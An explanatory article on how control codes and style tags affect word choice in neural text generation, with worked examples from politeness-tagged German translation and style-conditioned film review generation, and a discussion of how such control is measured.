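# Style Codes in Neural Text Generation: Do They Change the Words a Model Chooses?

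## What a control code is and how to test whether it works

A control code is an extra input to a language model that names a property the generated text should have, such as "formal", "short" or "positive". This property is called the code's attribute. A translation program may receive a tag for polite address along with the sentence to translate, and a headline generator may receive the word "short" before the article. A chatbot in 2026 may receive a plain request for a playful tone. In each case, the user hopes to get much the same content in different words. Since neural systems with such codes appeared around 2016, researchers have studied whether the words do change, how much they change, and how much less fluent or faithful to the source the text becomes.

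Control codes are also called control tokens, control variables or side constraints. The word "control" slightly overstates what they do. Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Controlling Pre-trained Language Models for Grade-Specific Text Simplification*, warn in a footnote that the term does not imply strict enforcement and that the tokens merely influence the model's behaviour. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) also notes that conditional models place no hard constraints on the output. A code shifts probabilities, so understanding its effect starts with how a language model chooses a word.

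### From p(x) to p(x|c)

A language model takes the words so far and computes a score for every item in its vocabulary. (The items are tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words; the difference rarely matters here.) A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program then takes the most probable word, or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text x is the product of these steps:

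p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the words people wrote. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the sum of −log p over all the words in the training texts, where p is the probability the network gives each word.

A control code c adds one more thing to the right of each bar. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, a language model from the company Salesforce, write it as

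p(x|c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, c)

Because c appears in every factor, it can affect the hundredth word as well as the first. Conditional training uses the same procedure as before, except that each text is paired with its code.

Bayes' rule gives a second way to read each factor:

p(xᵢ | earlier words, c) = p(xᵢ | earlier words) × p(c | earlier words, xᵢ) / p(c | earlier words)

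By Bayes' rule, a code raises a word's probability by the same factor that the word raises the code's probability. Weighted decoding therefore leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts its word scores during generation. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) describes a recent version that raises or lowers each candidate word's score according to how likely the word is to lead to a finished text with the attribute. Calculating this exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length, so TRACE approximates it with a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model. A system can also amplify the code's effect beyond what Bayes' rule prescribes.

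### Where the code enters

The simplest place to put a control code is at the front of the text. In CTRL, the domain code is the first token of every training sequence, and the attention layers let each later position draw on it. Translation and simplification systems usually add the tag to the source text, where the part of the network that generates the output can draw on it along with the rest of the source. *Multi-style Generative Reading Comprehension* (2019) instead makes the style token the first word of the answer, so that the part of the system that processes the passages never receives the token and cannot be influenced by the answer style.

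A token at the front is one item among hundreds, so the alternative is to supply the code again at every step as a vector, a short list of learned numbers. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, gave each value of each setting its own vector, joined the vectors end to end, and attached the result to the previous word each time their network produced a new one. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, list three places to supply the code in a chatbot: the end of the input, the symbol that starts the reply, or every step of the reply. They found that supplying it at every step was most effective. Both groups used recurrent networks, which pass information along from word to word. A transformer such as CTRL can use the first token directly at every step, so the finding may not apply to it.

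In current models, the code is usually part of the prompt. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats a dialogue with a model as a control process in the engineering sense. The prompt is the input, the generated text is the system's state, and a measurement such as length or a formality score is the output to steer.

### Where labels and values come from

Conditional training needs texts that already carry codes, usually millions of them, so labelling them by hand is seldom practical. Codes are easiest to get from metadata. Keskar and colleagues based most of CTRL's codes on web addresses and on each text's source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a section of the discussion site Reddit. Ficler and Goldberg labelled film reviews "professional" when the reviewer was a critic or held a special status on the review site.

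The same two authors used rules to label sentences. They called a sentence "personal" if it contained "I" or "my" and "descriptive" if at least 35% of its part-of-speech tags were adjectives, and they used word lists to assign themes such as plot or acting. For attributes without such surface marks, researchers train a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories. Tsai, Oraby and colleagues (2021), in *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation*, used rules for length (a reply of seven tokens or fewer counted as short) and pronouns, and classifiers for formality, sentiment and empathy.

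A control code inherits any errors in the labels used to train it. A model trained on the pronoun rule learns to write "I" and "my", which is only part of what a reader would call personal. Ficler and Goldberg also gave every sentence in a review the review's star rating, so praise in a bad review was labeled negative. They acknowledge this deficiency and suggest that it may explain some of their failures.

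During training, the code's value comes from the text the model is learning to produce, and is called an oracle value. In *MUSS* (2020), a system for simplifying sentences, the model receives a token for 80% if the human-written simplification is 80% as long as the original. A real user has no human-written simplification to measure. Test results with oracle values therefore need care, because the value carries information about the text that the evaluator will compare with the output.

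At the time of use, then, somebody or something has to pick the value.

- The user can choose it. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) offers levels from 0 to 3 for attributes such as "enthusiastic" and "playful". Between two versions of its invitation to a campus event, a full stop turns into an exclamation mark and "include workshops" into "feature workshops".
- The developer can fix it for everyone. MUSS tunes its four values on a validation set and keeps them for every test sentence, easy or hard.
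- A separate model or rule can predict it from the input. Agrawal and Carpuat train their simplifier on oracle values, and then a small second model estimates the values from the source text and the school grade of the intended reader.

In *Sentence-Level Content Planning and Style Specification for Neural Text Generation*, Hua and Wang (2019) built a generator that predicts the style of each sentence. When the system writes a counter-argument, a planning component first selects key phrases for the next sentence, then computes a probability for each of three styles: a claim, a supporting premise, or a functional remark such as "I understand what you said". The most probable style, represented as a vector, is then used to calculate the probability of every word in the sentence. The training labels came from rules. For example, a claim had to be shorter than 20 tokens and match a pattern such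 as "I believe". The user doesn't choose the style, but the predicted style enters the word probabilities in the same way as a user's choice would.

### Why a model may ignore its code

Conditional training lowers the loss only where the code helps the model predict the next word better than it could from the earlier words alone. If those words already reveal the attribute, the code helps little.

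The table shows an example in which a text begins "The film was" and the code is either formal or informal. The two middle columns give the probability of the next word with each code. The last two give the probability that a model without a code would assign, first if both registers are equally likely, then if earlier sentences have made the formal register 95% likely.

| Next word | Formal code | Informal code | No code, 50% formal | No code, 95% formal |
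|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| awesome | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| all other words | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

A word's surprise, in bits, is −log₂ of its probability. Conditional mutual information is the average surprise without the code minus the average surprise with it. *Contextual Information Allocation in Shared-State Cognitive Models* (2026), a paper from another field, gives the general definition as I(C;O|S) = H(O|S) − H(O|C,S), where H is average surprise. Here C is the code, O is the next word and S is the earlier words.

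If formal and informal texts are equally likely, the code saves 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.20) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.15) ≈ 0.096 bits in formal texts. The other words keep the same probabilities, so they add nothing to the sum. The same calculation gives 0.084 bits for informal texts, so the average saving is about 0.09 bits. If 95% of texts are formal, the code saves about 0.0015 bits in formal texts and 0.36 bits in informal ones, for an average of 0.95 × 0.0015 + 0.05 × 0.36 ≈ 0.02 bits.

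Nearly all of those 0.02 bits come from the one text in twenty where the code contradicts the context. This is the case users care about, since nobody needs a code to get formal wording out of a formal context. An ideal model would still follow the code when the two conflict, but real training has limited data and steps, and a model that never learned to do so would have a loss only 0.02 bits per word higher.

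Knowing the code reduces the average number of bits needed to predict a whole text by the mutual information between code and text. However long the text is, this reduction cannot exceed the information in the code itself. With two equally likely codes, the limit is one bit, compared with 400 bits for a hundred-word text at four bits per word.

The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from news headlines. In *FAST*, Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022) trained BART, a mid-sized model of the time, to write headlines with a code for either a short headline (up to about 55 characters) or a long one. They first tested how well the article alone predicts headline length. A classifier given only the article was right 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing the more common length. They then generated a headline with each code for every test article. The output had the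 requested length 89.6% of the time when the code matched the length of the original headline, and 64.1% of the time when it did not.

Part of that gap could exist because some articles may be impossible to sum up in 55 characters. But changing only the training data closed some of it. Chai and colleagues had the trained model write headlines with the opposite code, threw out those that missed the requested length, added the rest to the training set and trained again. The same article now came with both a short and a long headline, so the model could infer less from the article about which to write. On a test set with equal numbers of short and long headlines per article, control rose from 78.0% to 82.5%. When the misses were kept in the training data, control fell to 73%.

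Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, turned the mutual-information argument into a measurement. Their extra input was neighbouring sentences in a document rather than a tag, but the same logic applies to control codes. They ran one translation model with and without the extra input and measured how much the input reduced average surprise on the human translation. A model able to use earlier sentences did not necessarily do so. Adding one earlier sentence gave the largest drop, further sentences added little, and a model with large-scale pretraining made hardly any use of earlier sentences in the source language.

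The remedy was to blank out random words of the current source sentence during training, which makes that sentence less reliable relative to the context. The model then used the context more, even though no words were blanked out after training. In one example, the previous sentence mentioned the Church, and the model had to translate "it" into German. The ordinary model wrote "es", while the model trained with blanks wrote "sie", which agrees with the feminine "Kirche".

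### Flipping the code

Perplexity is the usual measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average of −ln p over the words in the text, where p is the probability the model gives each word. A model that gives every word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing among twenty equally likely words.

To test a code, a researcher computes the model's perplexity on human-written texts twice, first with the correct code and then with the opposite one. If perplexity doesn't change, the code has no effect on the model's probabilities for those words. Ficler and Goldberg ran this test on four of their settings, and perplexity rose with the opposite code in all four.

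The loss can rise sharply when the code is flipped even if the correct code helps only a little. In the film example with equally likely registers, leaving out the code raises the loss on the next word by 0.09 bits, while supplying the wrong code raises it by 0.39 bits.

A more basic limit is that the test uses text people wrote, not text the model generates. Perplexity would rise under the flipped code even if the code only shifted the probabilities of topics or names that happen to go with the label. A code can also affect a different attribute from the one it names. *Controllable Sentence Simplification* (2019) reports that models trained with a single token, for the rarity of words, the depth of the syntax or the similarity to the source, mainly produced shorter sentences. A flip test might well have registered an effect for each of these tokens, even though the effect was mainly on length.

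### Counting the outputs that have the attribute

Control effectiveness directly measures whether a control code works. It is the share of texts generated with the code that have the requested attribute, according to a rule or a classifier. Lorandi and Belz (2026) define it this way in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* and average over three classifiers, because individual classifiers can disagree about the same system.

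A percentage of this kind needs a baseline. If two codes are requested equally often, a model that ignores them and always writes formally scores 50%. If the evaluator instead takes the codes from an ordinary test set in which 95% of the texts are formal, the same model scores 95%. Requesting every code for every input, as Chai and colleagues did with their headlines, prevents this inflated score.

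The classifier is the other weak point, especially when it was also used in training. Tsai and colleagues used the same classifiers to label their data for formality, sentiment and empathy, to steer one family of their systems during generation, and to score the results. A system can then score well by reproducing the classifiers' mistakes.

Chai and colleagues' work on search advertisements indicates the size of the problem. Their codes named nine kinds of appeal, such as price or location. A classifier found the requested appeal in 68.1% of the ordinary model's advertisements, while human judges found it in 52.1%. After the retraining described above, in which the classifier decided which new examples to keep, the classifier's figure rose by 12.4 points and the judges' by 6.3. The retraining did improve the model, but by about half as much as the classifier measured.

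An average can also hide values that a model never produces. Cheng and colleagues point out that most work on control assumes that the desired output is attainable with the given kind of input, that it is attainable from any starting point in the conversation, and that the output follows the setting directly. They tested these assumptions on current models and found controllability "surprisingly fragile" and dependent on the task.

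They also derive how many outputs one must sample before calling a value unreachable. If one sorts the outputs into N categories, ignores any category with a probability below p, and accepts an error rate of δ, the sample must contain at least log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) outputs, and never fewer than N. For ten levels of formality, with p and δ both at 5%, the minimum is 104. If a level is missing from 104 outputs, one can say with 95% confidence that the model produces it less than 5% of the time under the prompts sampled.

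### Asking people

Human judges can recognise attributes that no rule captures, and can notice when a text satisfies a rule but is still useless. But their judgements depend heavily on who they are and how the question is asked. See and colleagues read 100 examples themselves and chose a setting that made their chatbot less likely to ignore what its partner had said. Paid online raters then scored the chatbot slightly worse at listening with that setting than without it. The researchers suspect that the raters were less tolerant of slightly nonsensical replies than the researchers were, and more tolerant of bland ones.

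In the same study, scores from 1 to 4 showed no clear gain in interest when the chatbot used rarer words. But when raters saw two conversations side by side and had to say which chatbot was more interesting, they preferred the one with rarer words in all three comparisons. A null result on a rating scale is therefore weak evidence that a code does nothing. Ratings also don't show why a text has an attribute. Judges who never see what the model writes with the opposite code may credit the code with wording that the context would have produced anyway.

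### Fluency and diversity

A text can have the requested attribute and still read badly, so evaluations usually report fluency as well. The common shortcut is to measure the generated text's perplexity under a separate language model and treat a low score as fluent. This penalises rare words even in well-written sentences, so a code meant to introduce formal or unusual vocabulary can appear to reduce fluency when it works.

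SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio, corrects for this. In Lorandi and Belz's notation it is

SLOR(S) = (ln p_M(S) − ln p_u(S)) / |S|

where p_M(S) is the probability that the scoring model gives to the sentence, |S| is its length, and p_u(S) is the product of the probabilities of its words taken singly, without context. Subtracting the second term removes the part of the surprise that is due merely to the words being uncommon. Higher is better. The two measures can rank the same systems very differently, and both depend on the model that does the scoring.

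Diversity matters because a code can push a model towards a few stock phrases. Distinct-n is the number of different sequences of n words divided by the total number of such sequences. "The film was good, the film was fun" has eight words, five of them different, so its Distinct-1 is 0.63. Five of its seven word pairs are different, so its Distinct-2 is 0.71. Distinct-n falls as a sample grows because common words recur, so only samples of similar size are comparable. A string of random words would score close to 1, so a high Distinct-n is a good sign only if the text is also fluent.

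## Politeness tags in machine translation

English uses "you" for everyone. German speakers have to choose between "du" (plural "ihr") for friends, family and children, and "Sie" for strangers and formal settings. A program translating "you" into German must therefore choose a form, even though the English often doesn't indicate which one is right. Politeness is a convenient first case because the effect of the tag shows in one or two words that a simple rule can find.

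Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, built a translation system that let the user request polite or informal forms of address. They trained a recurrent network on 5.58 million pairs of English and German film subtitles.

### Labelling the German and tagging the English

The subtitles came without politeness labels, so Sennrich and colleagues labelled the German side of each pair using rules they wrote and a program that analyses grammar. A sentence counted as informal if it contained "du", "dich", "dein" or another informal pronoun, or an imperative such as "Ruf mich zurück" ("Call me back"). "Rufen Sie mich zurück", which means the same, counted as polite because it contains "Sie".

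The German polite pronoun "Sie" differs from "sie", meaning "they", only in its capital letter, and any word has a capital at the start of a sentence. In that position, the rules counted "Sie" as polite only if the English sentence contained "you" or "your". This was the least reliable rule, so sentences that matched both classes were labelled informal. The rules labelled 0.48 million sentences polite and 1.09 million informal. The other 72% matched neither class and were labelled neutral.

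The politeness tag went at the end of the English sentence, like an extra word, so the network could use it whenever it produced a pronoun or verb.

Sennrich and colleagues gave each polite or informal sentence its tag with a probability of one half, so the network also learned to translate without a tag. Each neutral sentence received a randomly chosen tag with the same probability. If only sentences with "du" or "Sie" had carried tags, the presence of a tag would have indicated that the German addressed somebody, and the network might have inserted pronouns where none belonged. Because the probabilities were equal, only the tag's value was informative. A user could then set one tag for a whole film without knowing which lines needed a pronoun.

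### One sentence under both tags

With the informal tag or no tag, the system translated "Give me the telephone!" as "Gib mir das Telefon!". With the polite tag, it wrote "Geben Sie mir das Telefon!", changing the verb form and adding the pronoun "Sie" but keeping "mir das Telefon".

The model translated "You foolish boy" as "Du dummer Junge" under both tags. Sennrich and colleagues point out that neither "foolish" nor "boy" is likely in polite speech. The words in the source sentence influenced the translation more than the tag did, which can happen with any code that only shifts probabilities.

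The main test used 2,000 subtitles whose English text contained "you" or a related word. The same network translated them all, with only the tag changed between runs. The outputs were then sorted using the labelling rules.

| Tag | Polite | Informal | Neutral | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 351 | 1,471 | 178 | 20.7 |
| Polite | 1,728 | 64 | 208 | 17.9 |
| Informal | 28 | 1,831 | 141 | 20.2 |
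| Oracle | 567 | 1,272 | 161 | 23.9 |
| (Human reference) | 524 | 1,047 | 429 | – |

The polite tag produced polite sentences 86% of the time, and the informal tag produced informal ones 92% of the time. (Sennrich and colleagues report 96% and 98% because they also count neutral sentences as successes.) But without a tag, 18% of the outputs were polite and 74% were informal, so the polite tag added 69 percentage points and the informal tag only 18.

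On a second sample of 2,000 random subtitles, most of which addressed nobody, the tags hardly changed the number of neutral outputs: 1,385 without a tag, 1,386 with the polite tag and 1,365 with the informal one. Randomly tagging neutral training sentences had apparently taught the model not to add polite or informal forms of address where none were needed.

### What the BLEU scores mean for a user

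BLEU measures word overlap with a human reference translation. It uses the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, and the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four shares, usually multiplied by 100, with a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, but one sentence can show how politeness affects it.

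The reference for the telephone sentence is "Gib mir das Telefon!", so the informal output scores 100. If the exclamation mark counts as a word, the polite output shares 4 of its 6 words with the reference, 3 of its 5 pairs, 2 of its 4 triples and 1 of its 3 four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 0.067, and its fourth root is 0.51. The polite output is also a correct translation, but it scores only 51 because the reference translator chose the informal form.

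BLEU fell by 2.8 points when every sentence had the polite tag, because only about a quarter of the references were polite. The drop is not evidence that the German got worse, and Sennrich and colleagues did not ask human readers to judge the translations.

The gain of 3.2 points came from oracle tags, which the researchers took from the reference translations to simulate a user who controls the politeness. A subtitler who knows who is talking to whom could supply many of the same tags, but would have to switch tags as the speakers change. A user who set one tag for all 2,000 sentences would have gained nothing in BLEU, even with the more common informal form. The 3.2 points are best read as what the system could gain if someone always knew which form the reference translator had picked.

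### The same data in 2021

Xu and Yvon (2021), in *One Source, Two Targets*, repeated the experiment with the same subtitles and labels but a newer network, a transformer.

| Tag | Polite | Informal | Neutral | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 70 | 1,914 | 17.7 |
| Polite | 1,518 | 3 | 479 | 20.9 |
| Informal | 0 | 1,978 | 22 | 24.1 |
| Oracle | 406 | 1,043 | 551 | 30.2 |

The tags again worked, and the wrong form of address almost disappeared. When the polite tag failed, the output nearly always contained no form of address.

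The first row is surprising because, without a tag, the system avoided both forms in 96% of sentences, although every English source contained "you" or a related word. Xu and Yvon give no reason. The network may have learned to treat a missing tag as a sign of a neutral sentence, which the random tagging used in 2016 was meant to prevent.

Whatever the cause, it inflates the apparent value of the oracle tags. They score 12.5 points higher than the untagged system, but only 6.1 points higher than tagging every sentence as informal, which needs no reference. Part of this smaller gain may also come from information no user would have. There were only two tags, so sentences with a neutral reference presumably had no tag, and the system then avoided addressing anybody, as the reference did.

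Xu and Yvon focused mainly on a system with two linked output networks that generates the polite and informal translations at the same time. It controlled politeness about as well as the tags did.

### Plain requests to large models

Users of a large language model can now ask in ordinary words for a formal translation. Several 2026 studies measure the result on CoCoA-MT, a public test set in which each English sentence has a formal and an informal human translation, with the differing phrases marked. An output counts as formal if it contains a marked formal phrase and no marked informal one. The calculation excludes outputs that contain no marked phrase of either kind.

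In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model from Google. When the prompt simply told it to use a formal or informal register, the model used the right one in 95.0% of the scorable outputs, averaged over eight languages. Larger and newer models may well do better.

The 2016 system would score 96% for polite and 98% for informal requests if its neutral outputs were dropped in the same way. The test sentences differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that control over "du" and "Sie" was already about this good ten years ago. The advance is that one general model now has this control in many languages, without a network trained on politeness tags.

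A large model can also infer the register from a description of the situation. When Merx and colleagues described who was talking to whom without mentioning formality, accuracy was 93.1%. They got this result after replacing one of their "formal" situations, an online forum where two people had just met, with a professional conference. In the forum situation, the model had used formal address in 90% of scorable Hindi outputs but only 7% of German ones. Merx and colleagues conclude that it was following local custom, since Germans tend to address strangers online informally. A description leaves the choice of register to the model, so a user who needs "Sie" should ask for it.

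### How further training can remove the ability

Companies often train a general model further on translated texts to improve its translations. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) did this to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using a million Spanish–English sentence pairs. Before this training, the model's German translations followed requests for formal language 96.1% of the time and requests for informal language 91.8% of the time, an average of 94.0%. Afterwards, the average was 58.8%, where 50% is chance, even though the new training data contained no German. The average for translations into Spanish fell from 86.6% to 56.1%.

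The usual quality score did not reflect the loss of formality control. Translation between Spanish and English improved from 86.0 to 87.0 on COMET, a metric computed by a model trained on human ratings. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports the same pattern for models given five examples of the desired formality. Their control worsened as the amount of translation data in training increased, while COMET stayed fairly constant.

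Scholz and colleagues also tried a method that penalises changes to the weights most important for general tasks. It preserved most of the model's general abilities but not its control of formality. They suspect that translation training keeps changing the weights behind formality control. The training pairs also contained no formality requests, so training did not reward the model for following them.

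Adding 800 examples with formality requests brought accuracy back to 93.4% for German and 95.5% for Spanish. But when the test request used the phrase "formal tone" instead of the examples' "formal form of address", accuracy was 57.7% for German and 53.8% for Spanish. Much of the recovered control therefore depended on one particular phrase, as it would with a tag.

Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report in *North Small Translate* that early versions of a translation model from the software company Cohere struggled with tone and formality. Their solution resembles the 2016 method. They used a language model to label texts in eight languages as formal, informal or ambivalent, translated the texts into English with a translation model, and turned each label into an instruction in the prompt. They also paraphrased their translation instructions in thousands of ways, because fixed phrasing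 had led to overfitting. They publish no formality score, so it is unknown how well this worked.

### When politeness is spread over the sentence

In German, the choice between formal and informal mostly affects a pronoun and its verb. Hindi is similar. *Machine Translation to Control Formality Features in the Target Language* (Tyagi, Jung and Lee, 2023) gives "How are you?" as "āp kaise haĩ?" when formal and "tum kaise ho?" when informal. Korean marks several levels of politeness in its verb endings. Japanese also changes the verb, but a translation can have the right verb forms and still be rude, because polite speakers may also leave out the word for "you", apologise before a request, or begin with a phrase such as "Although I am still inexperienced" (*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, 2025).

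Results for such languages are weaker and harder to trust. In Merx and colleagues' test with described situations, Gemma reached 84.8% for Japanese, compared with 97.7% for German. Only 39% of the Japanese outputs contained a marked phrase and could be scored, compared with 72% of the German outputs.

A language model can judge politeness without marked phrases, but it can make mistakes too. In *LoCar* (2026), a study of Korean voice assistants for cars, such judges confused two neighbouring polite levels, "haeyo" and "hapsyo". Their agreement with human labels rose from 0.69 to 0.94 once a simple program checked the sentence endings.

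In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) tested ten systems on film dialogue translated among Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Indonesian. A language model wrote a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no questions for each scene and used it to judge the translations. Every system did best on meaning, worse on tone and worst on social fit, which includes register and honorifics.

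They then gave seven of the models different instructions for the harder scenes. With a bare request to translate, the Korean translations met 32.1% of the criteria. Adding the setting and the speakers' relationship raised this to 35.8%, and a structured brief that also asked the model to consider the translation's purpose raised it to 49.1%. Adding notes on the two languages and cultures raised it to 52.4%. These figures cover meaning and tone as well as politeness. The last gain is hard to interpret because the model that wrote the criteria had been given the same cultural notes. But most of the improvement came before that step, and the structured brief raised the score far more than the background facts alone did.

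Longer instructions can also make translations worse. Merx and colleagues gave Gemma models a sentence or two on the audience and tone of each text. With the smallest model (4 billion parameters), the share of Javanese translations that came out in the wrong language, or were not translations at all, rose from 7.0% to 45.5%. With the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, the share stayed below 0.6%.

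The measured effect of the instructions on the larger models' accuracy depends on whether the judging model can see them. It rated the 27-billion-parameter model's French translations 2.4 points out of 100 higher for meaning than those made without an instruction when it could see the instruction, and 2.3 points lower when it could not. Merx and colleagues suggest that a judging model without access to the instruction tends to score a deliberate change of wording as a departure from the source, but they have no human ratings to test this.

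## Six style settings for film reviews

Ficler and Goldberg tried six settings at once on film reviews, where style can affect almost any word, whereas a politeness tag mostly changes a pronoun and a verb. Their network generated single sentences with no source text to translate or summarise, so only the settings and chance determined what each sentence was about and how it sounded.

They collected about a million reviews of 7,500 films from Rotten Tomatoes and split them into 2.77 million sentences, setting aside about 4,300 for development and testing. They trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM) on the rest. An LSTM is a recurrent network that learns which information to carry forward and which to drop. At each step, it received 256 numbers for the previous token and 20 for each of the six settings.

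### Where the labels came from

| Setting | Basis of the label | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | Word lists | Plot 14.9%, acting 7.6%, effects 2.5%, production 1%, other 74% |
| Sentiment | Reviewer's rating of the film, out of 5 | Positive (4–5) 40.2%, neutral (3) 26%, negative (0–2) 28.5%, no rating 5.3% |
| Professional | Reviewer's status | Professional 8.1%, colloquial 91.9% |
| Personal | Contains "I" or "my" | Personal 20%, impersonal 80% |
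| Descriptive | At least 35% adjectives | Descriptive 1%, non-descriptive 99% |
| Length | Number of tokens | Up to 10: 33%, 11–20: 32.2%, 21–40: 27.4%, over 40: 7.4% |

To label each sentence's theme, Ficler and Goldberg sorted frequent review words that suggested a theme into four lists. A sentence got the theme with the most matching words, or "other" if it had none. The plot list contains "story" and "script", but also "characters", "scenery" and "scripture". The effects list includes "music", "cinematography" and "trailer".

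The theme, personal, descriptive and length settings depend only on the words in the sentence. The sentiment and professional settings depend on the review or its writer, so even a critic's casual remark counts as professional. This difference appears in nearly all the results.

### A saving of 0.07 bits per token

With the correct settings, the network had a perplexity of 23.3 on the test sentences. A second network, which Ficler and Goldberg trained on the same training sentences but without settings, had a perplexity of 24.4. The difference in average surprise is log₂(24.4/23.3) ≈ 0.07 bits per token.

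Part of this difference could be luck, because training the same network twice from different random starting points gives slightly different perplexities, and the paper reports only one figure for each network. The gap on the development sentences is similar (25.8 against 24.8), but it comes from the same two networks, so it doesn't rule out luck.

The saving had to be small because it cannot exceed the information in the codes. Given the shares in the table, the six labels together carry at most about 6 bits per sentence, or a third of a bit per token for an 18-token sentence.

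A small average improvement can also come from large changes at a few tokens. Most tokens, such as "the" after "one of", hardly depend on any setting. If the whole improvement came from one token in fifty, the settings would make that token about ten times as probable.

Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, describe a way to break down such averages. They take two texts that differ in a few key words, such as "herself" and "himself", and measure how much each token contributes to the difference in perplexity. In the four open models they tested, the key words contributed more than other words but never accounted for the whole difference. The same analysis of the film reviews would show how much of the 0.07 bits comes from words like "I" and "story".

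*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The probabilities had barely changed at 83% to more than 98% of token positions, depending on the training method, yet restoring the original model's choice at a small fraction of positions removed the gain in accuracy. Ordinary training on example texts, which is closer to conditional training, changed the probabilities at more positions, so the effects of the style settings may also be spread more widely.

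Ficler and Goldberg also trained separate networks on only the sentences with the desired labels. A separate network predicted better than the shared one when trained on 2.2 million impersonal sentences, and also when trained on the 821,000 of these that were positive and colloquial. When they narrowed the set further to the 612,000 without a theme word, the shared network predicted better. Settings are therefore most useful for rare combinations, where the shared network can use what it has learned from common ones.

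### Flipping one setting at a time

| Setting flipped | Perplexity | Extra bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | – |
| Personal | 27.5 | 0.24 |
| Descriptive | 27.2 | 0.22 |
| Professional | 25 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment | 24.3 | 0.06 |

These figures all come from one network, so random variation in training cannot explain the differences. Flipping the personal setting added more than three times as many bits as all six correct settings together removed. An increase of 0.24 bits per token makes an 18-token sentence about 20 times less probable.

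The labelling rule probably explains much of this. By definition, no impersonal sentence in training contained "I", so under that setting the network learns to give "I" a probability near zero, and a single "I" in a test sentence takes many bits to encode. Every personal sentence in training contained "I" or "my", so under the personal setting the network is likely to give a low probability to a sentence ending without either word.

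Ficler and Goldberg conclude that the network distinguishes personal voice and descriptiveness better than sentiment and professional style, but the comparison is not quite even. For sentiment they swapped only positive and negative, which leaves out nearly a third of the sentences. Since 99% of the sentences are non-descriptive, the descriptive figure may mostly reflect ordinary sentences being paired with a setting that calls for many adjectives. The labels for personal voice and descriptiveness, which had the two larger rises, also come from applying a rule to the sentence, while those for sentiment and professional style come from the reviewer's rating or status. Noisier labels would weaken a setting's effect even if the network learned all the settings equally well.

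### Scoring only the likeliest sentences

Ficler and Goldberg tested whether the network's sentences matched their settings. They generated 1,000 sentences for each combination of settings in the development set and ranked them by the probability the network gave them. They kept the top 100 for the most common combination and proportionally fewer for the others, so a combination one tenth as common contributed its top ten. This left 3,285 sentences.

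They also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, dividing every score by 0.6 before the softmax. A word that was twice as probable as another becomes 3.2 times as probable, so the network picks unlikely words less often. Both choices favour typical sentences, and the results may be worse for a user who asks for one sentence and accepts whatever the network produces.

| Requested value | Share in the data | Outputs that matched |
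|---|---|---|
| Personal | 20% | 100% |
| Impersonal | 80% | 99.85% |
| Descriptive | 1% | 85.7% |
| Non-descriptive | 99% | 96% |
| Plot | 14.9% | 98.7% |
| Acting | 7.6% | 95.3% |
| Production | 1% | 97.4% |
| Effects | 2.5% | 91.7% |
| Other theme | 74% | 99.9% |

The middle column gives the baseline for a network that ignores its settings. The descriptive setting raised the share of adjective-heavy sentences from the baseline of 1% to 85.7%. The non-descriptive setting had no measurable effect, since its 96% is below the 99% that sentences picked at random from the reviews would reach. The figures for rare values are rough. The outputs followed the proportions of the development set, so the figures for "descriptive" and "production" probably rest on a few dozen sentences each.

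The printed examples raise further doubt about the descriptive setting. Only two of the twelve sentences that Ficler and Goldberg list under it reach 35% adjectives by a plain count. If those twelve are closer to ordinary samples than the scored sentences were, the selection mattered a good deal.

Large length errors were also rare, with at most 2.6% of sentences falling more than two tokens outside the requested band. That figure leaves out smaller errors. Sentences requested at 11 to 20 tokens averaged 20.6, so about a quarter of them or more must have been too long.

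Each of these scores measures one setting at a time, but a user would want all the chosen settings to work together. If misses are independent, a request for a personal, descriptive sentence about effects meets all three requirements 1.00 × 0.857 × 0.917 ≈ 79% of the time. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured how such losses add up in 15 recent models, using rules to check the answers. With eight instructions in a prompt, the models followed each one 41% of the time on average, but all eight only 5.7% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven instructions.

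### When the same rule labels and scores

The 100% score for personal voice comes from applying the labelling rule to the output. It shows that the network writes "I" or "my" when asked, which is real control, since only a fifth of ordinary sentences contain either word. The score does not measure whether the sentences express a personal experience.

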